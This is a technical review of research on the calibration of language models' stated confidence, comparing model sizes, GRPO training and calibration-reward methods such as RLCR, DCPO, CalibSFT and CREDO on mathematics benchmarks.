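The results of *Confidence Bench*, the 200-question test of 15 commercial models by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, seem more favourable to larger models. They report that the larger model of each generation has the lower Brier score. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the last column below shows how much each model improves on the Brier score it would get with constant confidence. Each cell gives the larger model first.

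| Models | Brier score | ECE | Improvement on constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 | 0.079, 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 | 0.041, 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 | 0.029, −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 | 0.040, −0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 | −0.001, 0.012 |
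| GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano | 0.117, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.083 | 0.062, 0.075 |

The larger model has the lower Brier score in all six pairs, but a higher ECE in two of them and a smaller improvement over constant confidence in two. The Gemini 2.5 differences are within noise. GPT-5 Nano's result may overstate its calibration because it gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, the highest rate of any model, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design. Most such refusals across the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models were on questions about the exact wording of books.

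The amount of reasoning matters about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.141 at low effort, which is worse than Nano's 0.133. A comparison of model sizes therefore has to hold reasoning effort fixed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of these models. Researchers can infer from the product names that Opus is larger than Sonnet, but not by how much, so no one outside the companies can plot calibration against size. The test also has little to do with competition mathematics. Its 50 mathematical questions are precise calculations, such as multiplying a decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding, and they were easy for nearly all the models.

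### Base models and agreement

Nakkiran and colleagues report that three earlier groups, starting with Kadavath and colleagues (2022), observed that larger base models can be better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability of the next token, such as the letter B. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't find this improvement when they measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, because even small base models that answered immediately were already well calibrated. The results may differ because a small model has to learn which letter goes with which option before its letter probabilities mean much, a step that free-form answers don't require.

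Because developers often don't disclose how much data and computing they used, Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and plotted calibration error against it. They found no correlation for base models that answered immediately. A more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. After allowing for this, they found little relation between error and accuracy in the overconfident set-ups, which were mostly instruction-tuned models.

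In underconfident set-ups, calibration error also had little relation to accuracy, except that it tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. Weak majorities could keep the error high even near 100% accuracy, and Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether the tendency to fall is robust.

### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models with equal accuracy. Fan and colleagues' 4B and 8B models come close, with accuracies of 42.5% and 44.0% on the same problems. Their ECEs differ by 0.006 and their AUROCs by 0.001. For this pair, doubling the number of parameters made almost no difference to the quality of stated confidence.

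Shen's results include several cases where models from different families had similar scores. On TruthfulQA, three models scored between 41% and 43%. ECE was 0.412 for the 1.5B Qwen model, 0.425 for the 3B Llama model and 0.541 for the 4B Gemma model, so the largest was the worst calibrated. On ARC-Challenge, three models scored between 72% and 76%, and the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest ECE. Family seems to matter more than size in these comparisons.

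OpenAI's models are a counterexample. In Han and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, o3 and o4-mini were about equally accurate, but o3, presumably the larger model, was 22 points less confident on average. However, o4-mini was 19 points less confident than o3-mini, the previous generation's "mini" model, so training could explain both differences.

A proper experiment would compare several sizes of model from one family, all with the same training data and later training. Each model would attempt every problem in a large pool perhaps 64 times. The researcher would use half of the attempts to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem and the other half to measure its confidence and accuracy, to avoid mistaking bad luck for difficulty.

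The researcher would then choose problems for each model so that every model had the same mix of chances of success, such as 200 problems in each fifth of the range from 0 to 1. Matching average accuracy isn't enough. One model might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first can reach an AUROC of 1 just by recognising which problems it can solve, while the second has to find the mistakes in individual solutions.

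Matching the mixtures allows a fair test of all three meanings of "better calibrated". If size itself made models more cautious, the larger model would state lower confidence on the problems it solves 30% of the time, for example, than the smaller model states on the problems that it solves 30% of the time.

The larger model's problems would be harder, though. If models state lower confidence on problems that merely look hard, the larger model would seem more cautious for that reason alone. A second comparison could use only problems that both models solve equally often. Both models would then face the same problems, but these would be unusual ones on which the extra parameters don't help. If the larger model did better in both comparisons, size would be a much more convincing explanation. Thirty AIME problems are far too few for either comparison, but the 5,000 test problems in MATH might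 be enough for small models, which still fail many of them.

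## What training on correct answers does to confidence

GRPO training affected the Qwen3 models' calibration more than model size did, and it lowered their ECE. Many papers on RLVR nevertheless say that it makes models overconfident. Ma and colleagues argue this most explicitly.

### The argument

The argument starts from the reward, which ignores the model's confidence and depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Next comes a short proof that the best policy is a perfectly sharp one. For a fixed problem, let p(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y. Its expected reward is

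J = Σ p(y), over every correct solution y.

J is a linear function of the probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Under these constraints, a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, where one solution has probability 1 and the others have 0. That solution must be correct, because otherwise J would be 0.

Finally, the sharpness has to carry over to problems that the model gets wrong. A model's probabilities change gradually with its input, so one that is nearly certain of its solution to a problem will be nearly certain on very similar problems. But a small change to a problem can change its answer. In the counting problem from the first section, raising the upper limit from 840 to 841 changes the answer from 112 to 113, and a model that kept writing its old solution would be nearly certain of a wrong answer.

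### Where the argument is weak

A reward based only on whether the answer is correct neither penalizes nor encourages overconfidence. If the model states its confidence after each answer during training, the answer is already right or wrong by then, so the reward is the same whatever number it writes, and the updates towards different numbers cancel out on average. The stated confidence can still drift, because the same parameters produce both the solution and the number.

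The corner in the proof is one of many maxima. J is also 1 if a model writes one correct solution half the time and a different correct solution the other half. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct solutions is optimal.

The way training proceeds gives a better reason to expect sharpening. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score per solution, each training step raises a correct solution's score in proportion to p(y)(1 − J), where p(y) is that solution's probability and J is the total probability of all correct solutions. If two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the likelier one gets four times the increase, so its lead grows. But the increases shrink as J approaches 1. Under GRPO, they disappear once all the answers in a group are correct, because none of them scores above the average. Training can therefore stop long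 before one solution has all the probability.

A model that gives probability 1 to the correct answer on every training problem isn't overconfident on those problems, because it always solves them. Overconfidence arises only if this certainty extends to new problems, which is the least secure part of the argument. Because the model's probabilities change gradually as a problem changes, they stay nearly the same under a small enough alteration, but a new AIME problem may not be a small alteration of any training problem.

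The proof also concerns the probabilities a model assigns to whole solutions, not the confidence it states. A model could write nearly the same solution every time and still report a confidence of 0.4 at the end.

### Ma and colleagues' experiment

To test the claim, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on DeepScaleR, with the model's long-reasoning mode off. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which matches the proof's assumption that nothing constrains the probabilities. They report that on AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

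In the main results table, positive calibration error for token-based confidence rose from an average of 0.312 to 0.362 over all five tests, and from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME 2024 alone. The average error for stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

If the average confidence is a geometric mean of token probabilities, the model became much sharper. Raising the mean from 0.88 to 0.98 raises the probability of a 1,000-token solution from about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is still far below the proof's case, in which a single solution has a probability of 1.

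However, like the starting value, 0.98 doesn't fit the results table, because mean confidence on AIME 2024 after training can be at most 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.92 for stated confidence.

The positive calibration errors have a more serious problem, the inconsistency noted earlier for AIME 2024. For token-based confidence after GRPO, they exceed ECE on every test, which the printed definition doesn't allow:

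| Token-based confidence | ECE before | ECE after | Positive error before | Positive error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.104 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.204 | 0.160 | 0.255 | 0.277 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.329 | 0.264 | 0.315 | 0.370 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.461 | 0.370 | 0.431 | 0.505 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.483 | 0.556 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.312 | 0.362 |

Ma and colleagues may have calculated positive calibration error by dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number of answers. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.3 on all 100 of its answers before training, and by 0.4 on 50 of them after training, with the rest calibrated. Its ECE falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but a measure that averages over only the overconfident answers rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The rise in positive calibration error is the main numerical evidence that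 GRPO damaged calibration, but under the printed definition the average after training could have been at most 0.248.

The ECE figures suggest the opposite. Ma and colleagues report ECE on five tests, before and after training, for Qwen3-8B (with both kinds of confidence), Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. ECE fell in 19 of these 20 comparisons and rose in one, from 0.710 to 0.731 for the Llama model on AIME 2024.

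### Accuracy catches up with confidence

Fan and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO on the same collection of problems and got a much larger improvement. Averaged over seven mathematics sets and three training runs, accuracy rose from 0.439 to 0.706, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199, and AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775.

Nearly all of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. Before training, mean confidence was at most 0.911. If it had stayed at that level while accuracy rose to 0.706, ECE would have been 0.205, almost exactly what Fan and colleagues measured. GRPO therefore left the average stated confidence about the same.

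In Ma and colleagues' results for stated confidence, the model became both more confident and better calibrated. The limit rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on average. Accuracy rose by 11 points, which would have lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.325 if confidence had not changed, but ECE fell only to 0.372.

The two groups' results for stated confidence on the tests they share are:

| Test | Accuracy, Ma | ECE, Ma | AUROC, Ma | Accuracy, Fan | ECE, Fan | AUROC, Fan |
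|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83% → 88% | 0.115 → 0.105 | 0.566 → 0.475 | 82% → 94% | 0.118 → 0.028 | 0.663 → 0.732 |
| AMC 2023 | 62% → 72% | 0.370 → 0.277 | 0.567 → 0.519 | 60% → 86% | 0.329 → 0.083 | 0.620 → 0.787 |
| AMC 2024 | 43% → 59% | 0.492 → 0.370 | 0.627 → 0.544 | 50% → 78% | 0.416 → 0.149 | 0.640 → 0.722 |
| AIME 2024 | 26% → 40% | 0.534 → 0.515 | 0.674 → 0.556 | 24% → 61% | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.674 → 0.820 |
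| AIME 2025 | 18% → 28% | 0.665 → 0.593 | 0.612 → 0.568 | 17% → 45% | 0.714 → 0.396 | 0.653 → 0.826 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell after training on every test in both laboratories. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell on every test in one laboratory and rose on every test in the other. After Ma and colleagues' training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and slightly worse on MATH-500.

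Fan and colleagues' Brier scores imply that the model's average confidence in its wrong answers on the three AIME exams fell from about 0.89 before GRPO to at most about 0.81 afterwards. Some of this drop would be expected even if the model's judgment had not improved, because the problems it still fails are harder. A confidence of 0.8 in wrong answers is still far too high, and on AIME 2025 the trained model was right 45% of the time with a mean confidence of up to 0.85.

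The trained model's confidence is also more useful for choosing which answers to keep. Across all seven sets, keeping the most confident half of its answers instead of the most confident nine tenths cut the error rate by about a third, from 11.2% to 7.3%. The same change cut the starting model's error rate by about a seventh.

Fan and colleagues also tested the claim that sharpness carries over by giving their models a kind of problem the models hadn't been trained on. After GRPO on mathematics, accuracy on programming problems rose by 4 points, from 45.5% to 49.5%, and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.315. After GRPO on programming, accuracy on mathematics rose by 12.5 points and ECE fell by 0.137. If the training had made the model state higher confidence on unfamiliar problems, ECE should have fallen by less than accuracy rose. In both cases it fell by more, though the training runs varied enough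 that the excess could be noise.

### When the reward depends on a probability

Both Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues cite *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which found severe overconfidence after GRPO, but on a task very different from solving mathematics problems. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a strictly proper score.

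In the first experiment, a minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for questions from 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. After training with GRPO, ECE was 0.239 in the first experiment and 0.292 in the second. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, it was at most 0.005 and 0.040, respectively. GRPO's ECE fell to 0.002 and 0.036 when Bereket and Leskovec stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

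To see why the division matters, suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half of a group's predictions are 0.8 and half are 0.9. If the event happens, a prediction of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a prediction of 0.8 scores −0.22. If it doesn't, they score −2.30 and −1.61. On average, 0.8 scores higher, because its large advantage when the event doesn't happen outweighs its small disadvantage when it does.

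Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size, so whichever prediction does better scores +1 and the other scores −1. The prediction of 0.9 does better 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, while the prediction of 0.8 averages −0.6. GRPO therefore reinforces 0.9, then moves to still higher values by the same process. In the first experiment, it ended up predicting the lowest available probability for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and the highest for every category with a true rate above 0.5.

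This can't happen in ordinary RLVR on competition problems, where the reward is 1 or 0 for the answer itself. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts in training but never makes a wrong answer score above a right one. The result is therefore a warning about rewarding stated probabilities with GRPO, but poor evidence that rewarding correct answers causes overconfidence.

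### Reasoning models and instruction-tuned models

Studies of finished models address a broader question, because developers build reasoning models in several ways. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared instruction-tuned models with two kinds of reasoning model. Some had learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, while others had then also been trained with reinforcement learning. They ran the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 five times and asked the models to state their confidence from 0% to 100%.

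| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.87 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 0.81 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Imitation, then RL on code | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.85 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.90 |
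| Skywork-32B | Imitation, then RL on mathematics | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.70 |

The large differences in ECE between the instruction-tuned models and the rest mostly reflect differences in accuracy. At 32 billion parameters, imitation raised accuracy by 56 points and lowered ECE by 0.51, so average confidence probably didn't fall. This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the imitation models started from Qwen2.5 base models, not the instruction-tuned ones.

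The step from imitation to reinforcement learning is a cleaner comparison. At 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 11 points and ECE fell by 0.12, so confidence again stayed about the same. Skywork-32B, however, had a lower ECE than its predecessor even though its accuracy was 14 points lower. With only 60 problems, the difference in ECE could be noise, but the limit on mean confidence also fell by 20 points and AUROC rose to 0.928. This model seems to have become more cautious, the opposite of what the argument about RLVR predicts.

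The way a model is asked for its confidence affects calibration about as much as its training does. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second turn, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.289, so the amount by which it exceeded R1-Distill-32B's shrank from 0.51 to 0.10. With the same second-turn request, the 14-billion-parameter imitation model had a slightly lower ECE (0.223) than the one trained with reinforcement learning (0.244).

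On short factual questions, the smaller reasoning models were usually worse calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA was 0.625 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.719 after imitation and 0.705 after reinforcement learning. The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Over two factual tests, they each left about 100 questions unanswered, compared with 1,136 for the instruction-tuned 14B model, but they were no more accurate.

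*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons and offers evidence that higher accuracy isn't the only cause. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its instruction-tuned counterpart, but its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher. The paper attributes such gains to trying alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when the researchers removed these steps. It also improved in instruction-tuned models given examples of them.

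The most direct test of this explanation would compare one model with its reasoning mode on and off. The paper reports this comparison for Qwen3-32B, but in both main results tables its reasoning-mode figures are identical to those of a different model, QwQ, so one set is presumably a copying error. The mathematics questions in the study were also multiple-choice. On both mathematics sets, GLM-Z1 had a lower AUROC than its counterpart.

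### Studies that find reasoning models overconfident

Mei and colleagues reach a less favourable verdict, but they examine whether reasoning models are overconfident and mostly don't compare them with matched models that lack this training. Their one comparison is with GPT-4 before its training on human preferences. GPT-4's calibration figure comes from the probabilities of answer letters, while the reasoning models' figures come from stated confidence.

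They also found that each model's ECE fell as its accuracy rose from one test to another, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. This happens when confidence stays high across tests, as it does for Qwen3-8B. Each correlation is based on only five tests.

The finding that models become more overconfident with longer reasoning depends on the test. On GPQA, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, averaged over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On SimpleQA, where thinking longer seldom supplies a missing fact, accuracy barely rose and ECE rose more than accuracy did. Competition problems are probably closer to GPQA, since more working often leads to the answer.

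*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, using the token probability of the final answer letter as confidence. Instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter in most model families. The same happened in two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral. Two others, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, kept their probabilities spread out and were about as well calibrated as base models, or better.

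Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the split, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test this. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce sharp token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues found that reasoning models can also be well calibrated on easier mathematics when confidence is measured by agreement among samples.

### What remains in dispute

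Much of the conflict arises because the studies address different questions. Reasoning models are still overconfident on hard tests, but usually less so than instruction-tuned models on the same mathematics problems. Training can also sharpen token probabilities while the gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrinks.

Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues really do disagree about how GRPO affects discrimination, because they used the same starting model and training collection and measured the same thing. Ma and colleagues trained without asking the model for a confidence, used half the learning rate, and cut responses off at 3,000 tokens, compared with 8,192 for Fan and colleagues. At evaluation, Fan and colleagues' prompt also had the model look for weak steps before stating its confidence. Testing each group's trained model with the other group's prompt would show how much of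 the difference comes from the wording.

The evidence so far favours an improvement, at least with longer responses. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digit probabilities, AUROC still rose with GRPO, from 0.765 to 0.864, so the model had more information about its mistakes and wasn't just writing more varied numbers. In both of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, AUROC was higher with imitation followed by reinforcement learning than with imitation alone. Ma and colleagues found that token probabilities got slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.749, a much smaller decline than for stated confidence.

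## Training models to report calibrated confidence

GRPO lowers ECE mainly by raising accuracy, and the model's stated confidence stays about as high as before. Researchers have also tried to change the confidence itself. The method that needs the least compute keeps the model's weights fixed and corrects its stated confidence afterwards.

### Rescaling after training

Platt scaling, which Shen applied to small models, fits a slope and a constant to problems with known answers. Temperature scaling has no constant and can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it is poorly suited to the AIME. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the starting Qwen3-8B model gets 17% of AIME 2025 problems right, so a stated confidence of 0.9 would still be at least 33 points too high after temperature scaling.

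Both methods keep the answers in the same order, so neither can improve AUROC. Improving the ranking requires new information. Xu and colleagues get it by combining the answers to their five prompts before a final Platt scaling. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, their full method lowered ECE from 0.595 to 0.056 and raised AUROC from 0.666 to 0.844.

A correction fitted on MATH can also fail on the AIME, because an answer with the same confidence is less likely to be right on a harder test. Qwen3-8B's overall odds of answering correctly are 22 times lower on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500. Even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both tests, only 29% of the AIME 2025 answers to which the MATH correction assigns a confidence of 0.9 would be right.

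Lowering b by ln 22, or about 3.1, would fix this, but choosing that correction requires knowing the model's accuracy on the new test. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem because they fit and test their corrections on the same dataset. Zollo and colleagues encountered it when they moved their step function from one set of mathematics problems to another.

### A reward for stating the true probability

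*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, introduced RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model solves a problem, states a confidence c and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, then

expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

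The stated confidence c affects the expected reward only through the term (c − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the expected reward is highest when c = p. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, which averages 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Stating 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.49 if it is right and 0.09 if it is wrong, which averages 0.21.

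A model that states its true probability p of being right earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model never gains by giving a worse answer that it can be surer about. Some other strictly proper scores lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, a calibrated answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would earn 0.

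GRPO can still distort the incentive. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the −c² term. GRPO divides these slight differences by their small standard deviation, which produces a full-sized update towards lower confidence. Eight right answers produce a similar update towards higher confidence. This resembles the effect that Bereket and Leskovec found with random outcomes, and it may be why Ma and colleagues saw RLCR drive stated confidence towards extreme values.

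A later variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration sets up a conflict between them. Their proof compares gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's parameters. For a fixed problem, they give each possible solution y a fixed confidence φ(y), and define the model's confidence as the average

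C = Σ p(y) φ(y).

Suppose a model's mean confidence C is higher than its accuracy A, and correct solutions tend to have higher confidence φ than wrong ones. Raising A shifts probability to correct solutions, which also raises C. Lowering C shifts probability to solutions with low φ, which are more often wrong. The gradients for raising A and lowering C therefore point in opposing directions, and the strength of this opposition is proportional to the covariance between correctness and φ.

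One weakness is the fixed φ. A model can learn to state a lower confidence after the same solution, which reduces C without changing A.

Calibration depends on the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and training can change both. Suppose a model writes a correct solution with confidence 0.95 half the time and an incorrect one with confidence 0.85 the other half. Its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.50. If training raises the probability of a correct solution to 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31.

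This holds generally when the calibration loss is (C − A)². The proof differentiates the loss only with respect to C. With the movement of A included, the inner product of the two gradients becomes

2(C − A) × (Var(z) − Cov(z, φ)).

Since z is 0 or 1, Cov(z, φ) equals Var(z) times the difference between the average φ of correct solutions and that of wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the product is never negative for an overconfident model. Therefore, under Ma and colleagues' own assumptions, accuracy and calibration don't conflict.

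RLCR could still slow learning in another way. At confidence c, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c², so being right adds 2c to the reward, which is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1. In a group with a right answer at 0.1, a wrong one at 0.1 and a wrong one at 0.9, the rewards are 0.19, −0.01 and −0.81. Most of the training signal discourages the confident mistake, and little of it encourages the right solution.

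### DCPO: separate rewards

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then its confidence, c. The solution's tokens get the usual reward for a correct answer, and the confidence tokens get −|c − t|. The target t is halfway between the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of its group. If three of the eight answers in a group are right, t is 0.69 for the right ones and 0.19 for the wrong ones.

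The group's success rate varies less than a single outcome, but using it alone gives right and wrong answers the same target. Average ECE on five mathematics tests was 0.209 with the group's rate alone, 0.138 with the answer's own correctness alone and 0.128 with an equal mix of the two. When Ma and colleagues merged the two rewards again, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, so separating the rewards evidently helped in practice, whether or not the proof holds.

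The absolute difference is an odd choice because it isn't strictly proper. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and can't tell which of its solutions are right. The targets are about 0.65 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones. They average 0.3, but the expected reward is highest when the model reports their median, 0.15. For a problem it solves 70% of the time, the expected reward is highest at 0.85. The reward therefore pushes confidence away from the middle of the scale. Ma and colleagues' proof that the optimal confidence is calibrated assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they use.

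### CalibSFT: teaching the whole range first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that a model already writes. If a model states 0.3 once in 200 answers, only 4% of groups of eight answers contain a 0.3, and the other groups provide no signal that 0.3 would have been better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines this problem, starting from the observation that stated values cluster before training. It proves that the gradient for each value is proportional to the model's probability of writing it.

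The remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each training problem from the starting model and replaced each stated confidence with the same kind of target that DCPO uses. Because 61% of the targets were 0 or 1, they drew an equal number of examples for each of 100 confidence values, for a total of 34,900. The model learned the confidence from every example but the reasoning only from correct solutions, so that it wouldn't imitate mistakes.

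After RLCR alone, three confidence values accounted for 68% of Qwen3-8B's answers on an average mathematics test, compared with 21% when CalibSFT came first. Adding CalibSFT also lowered average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. Results were less consistent when CalibSFT was added before DCPO. Average ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.104, but ECE rose on all three AIME exams, for example from 0.085 to 0.119 on AIME 2024.

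The extra stage takes 9 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR, but sampling the solutions takes another 147. Researchers can reuse those samples for other training methods.

### CREDO: reading two tokens

Fan and colleagues do away with the written number. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, H for high and L for low. After the solution and a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, the software reads the probabilities of these tokens and computes

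c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

If H has probability 0.6 and L has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and two answers rarely have the same confidence.

It also makes training more direct. With a written number, the model tries a value and receives a reward. CREDO can instead calculate how the squared error (c − t)² changes with c and adjust the parameters to reduce it, even if the model has never produced a better value. The target t is again the average of the answer's correctness and the group's success rate.

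This target makes the confidence somewhat less accurate by design, in exchange for a steadier signal. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, but the content of one solution shows that it has a 90% chance of being right. With groups of eight solutions, the best confidence for that solution under this target is 0.64, because the group's success rate lowers it.

CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its solutions. In training, it gives more weight to outcomes that differ from that confidence, such as a correct answer that the model gave a confidence of 0.2. In a single run, average accuracy was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% without it.

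### Results on MATH-500 and the AIME

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with all four methods, three times each:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 ECE | AIME 2025 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.9% | 0.028 | 45.1% | 0.396 | 0.826 |
| RLCR | 93.2% | 0.078 | 38.2% | 0.345 | 0.871 |
| DCPO | 94.4% | 0.048 | 47.8% | 0.388 | 0.882 |
| CREDO | 95.3% | 0.051 | 50.4% | 0.129 | 0.941 |

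On MATH-500, ordinary GRPO has the lowest ECE, but at 94% accuracy there is little overconfidence for the other methods to correct.

On AIME 2025, CREDO is far ahead of the other three methods. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.63 for CREDO, 0.73 for RLCR, 0.85 for GRPO and 0.87 for DCPO. So CREDO lowered confidence as well as raising accuracy, whereas DCPO left confidence about as high as GRPO did. CREDO's Brier score is 0.122, about half what it would score with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. The other methods score between 0.291 and 0.359, which is worse than they would score with a constant confidence equal to their own accuracy.

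In Fan and colleagues' reliability diagrams for all seven mathematics sets combined, GRPO, RLCR and DCPO each have only a handful of points, most of them below the diagonal. CREDO's points cover the whole confidence range and stay close to the diagonal. Easier problems dominate these diagrams, so they are weak evidence of calibration on the AIME.

The CalibSFT paper plots reliability diagrams separately for each test. After RLCR alone, Qwen3-8B was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on AIME 2026, so only lowering every confidence would have made calibration on MATH-500 worse. Adding CalibSFT moved both diagrams towards the diagonal and reduced ECE from 0.075 to 0.039 on MATH-500 and from 0.232 to 0.120 on AIME 2026.

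Better ranking also helps users filter out wrong answers. If a user keeps only the most confident half of the answers to Fan and colleagues' mathematics problems, 7.3% of the kept answers are wrong for the model trained with GRPO, 4.8% with RLCR, 4.2% with DCPO and 1.4% with CREDO.

### Does the model already have the information?

Fan and colleagues also trained a separate predictor of correctness on top of a GRPO model, without letting it affect how the model learned to solve problems. In runs with the same random seed, the predictor had an average ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933, while the ordinary GRPO model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.174 and an AUROC of 0.820. A model rewarded only for correct answers therefore contains much of the information it needs for calibrated confidence, and a large part of its overconfidence arises when it turns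 that information into a written number.

Ma and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token probabilities, and its AUROC averaged only 0.575. They suggest that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations too much for later correction to work. But the model's ordinary token-probability confidence, a simple formula applied to much the same data, had an average AUROC of 0.749, which suggests a problem with the network.

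### The same methods in three laboratories

Each paper finds that its own method works best. Developers know how to tune their own method and may spend less effort on its rivals, so the results for shared baselines are a useful check. All three groups trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR problems and measured the ECE of stated confidence:

| Test and method | Ma and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | CalibSFT paper |
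|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correctness reward only | 0.105 | 0.028 | 0.084 |
| MATH-500, RLCR | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| MATH-500, DCPO | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.065 |
| AIME 2024, correctness reward only | 0.515 | 0.254 | 0.412 |
| AIME 2024, RLCR | 0.224 | 0.196 | 0.197 |
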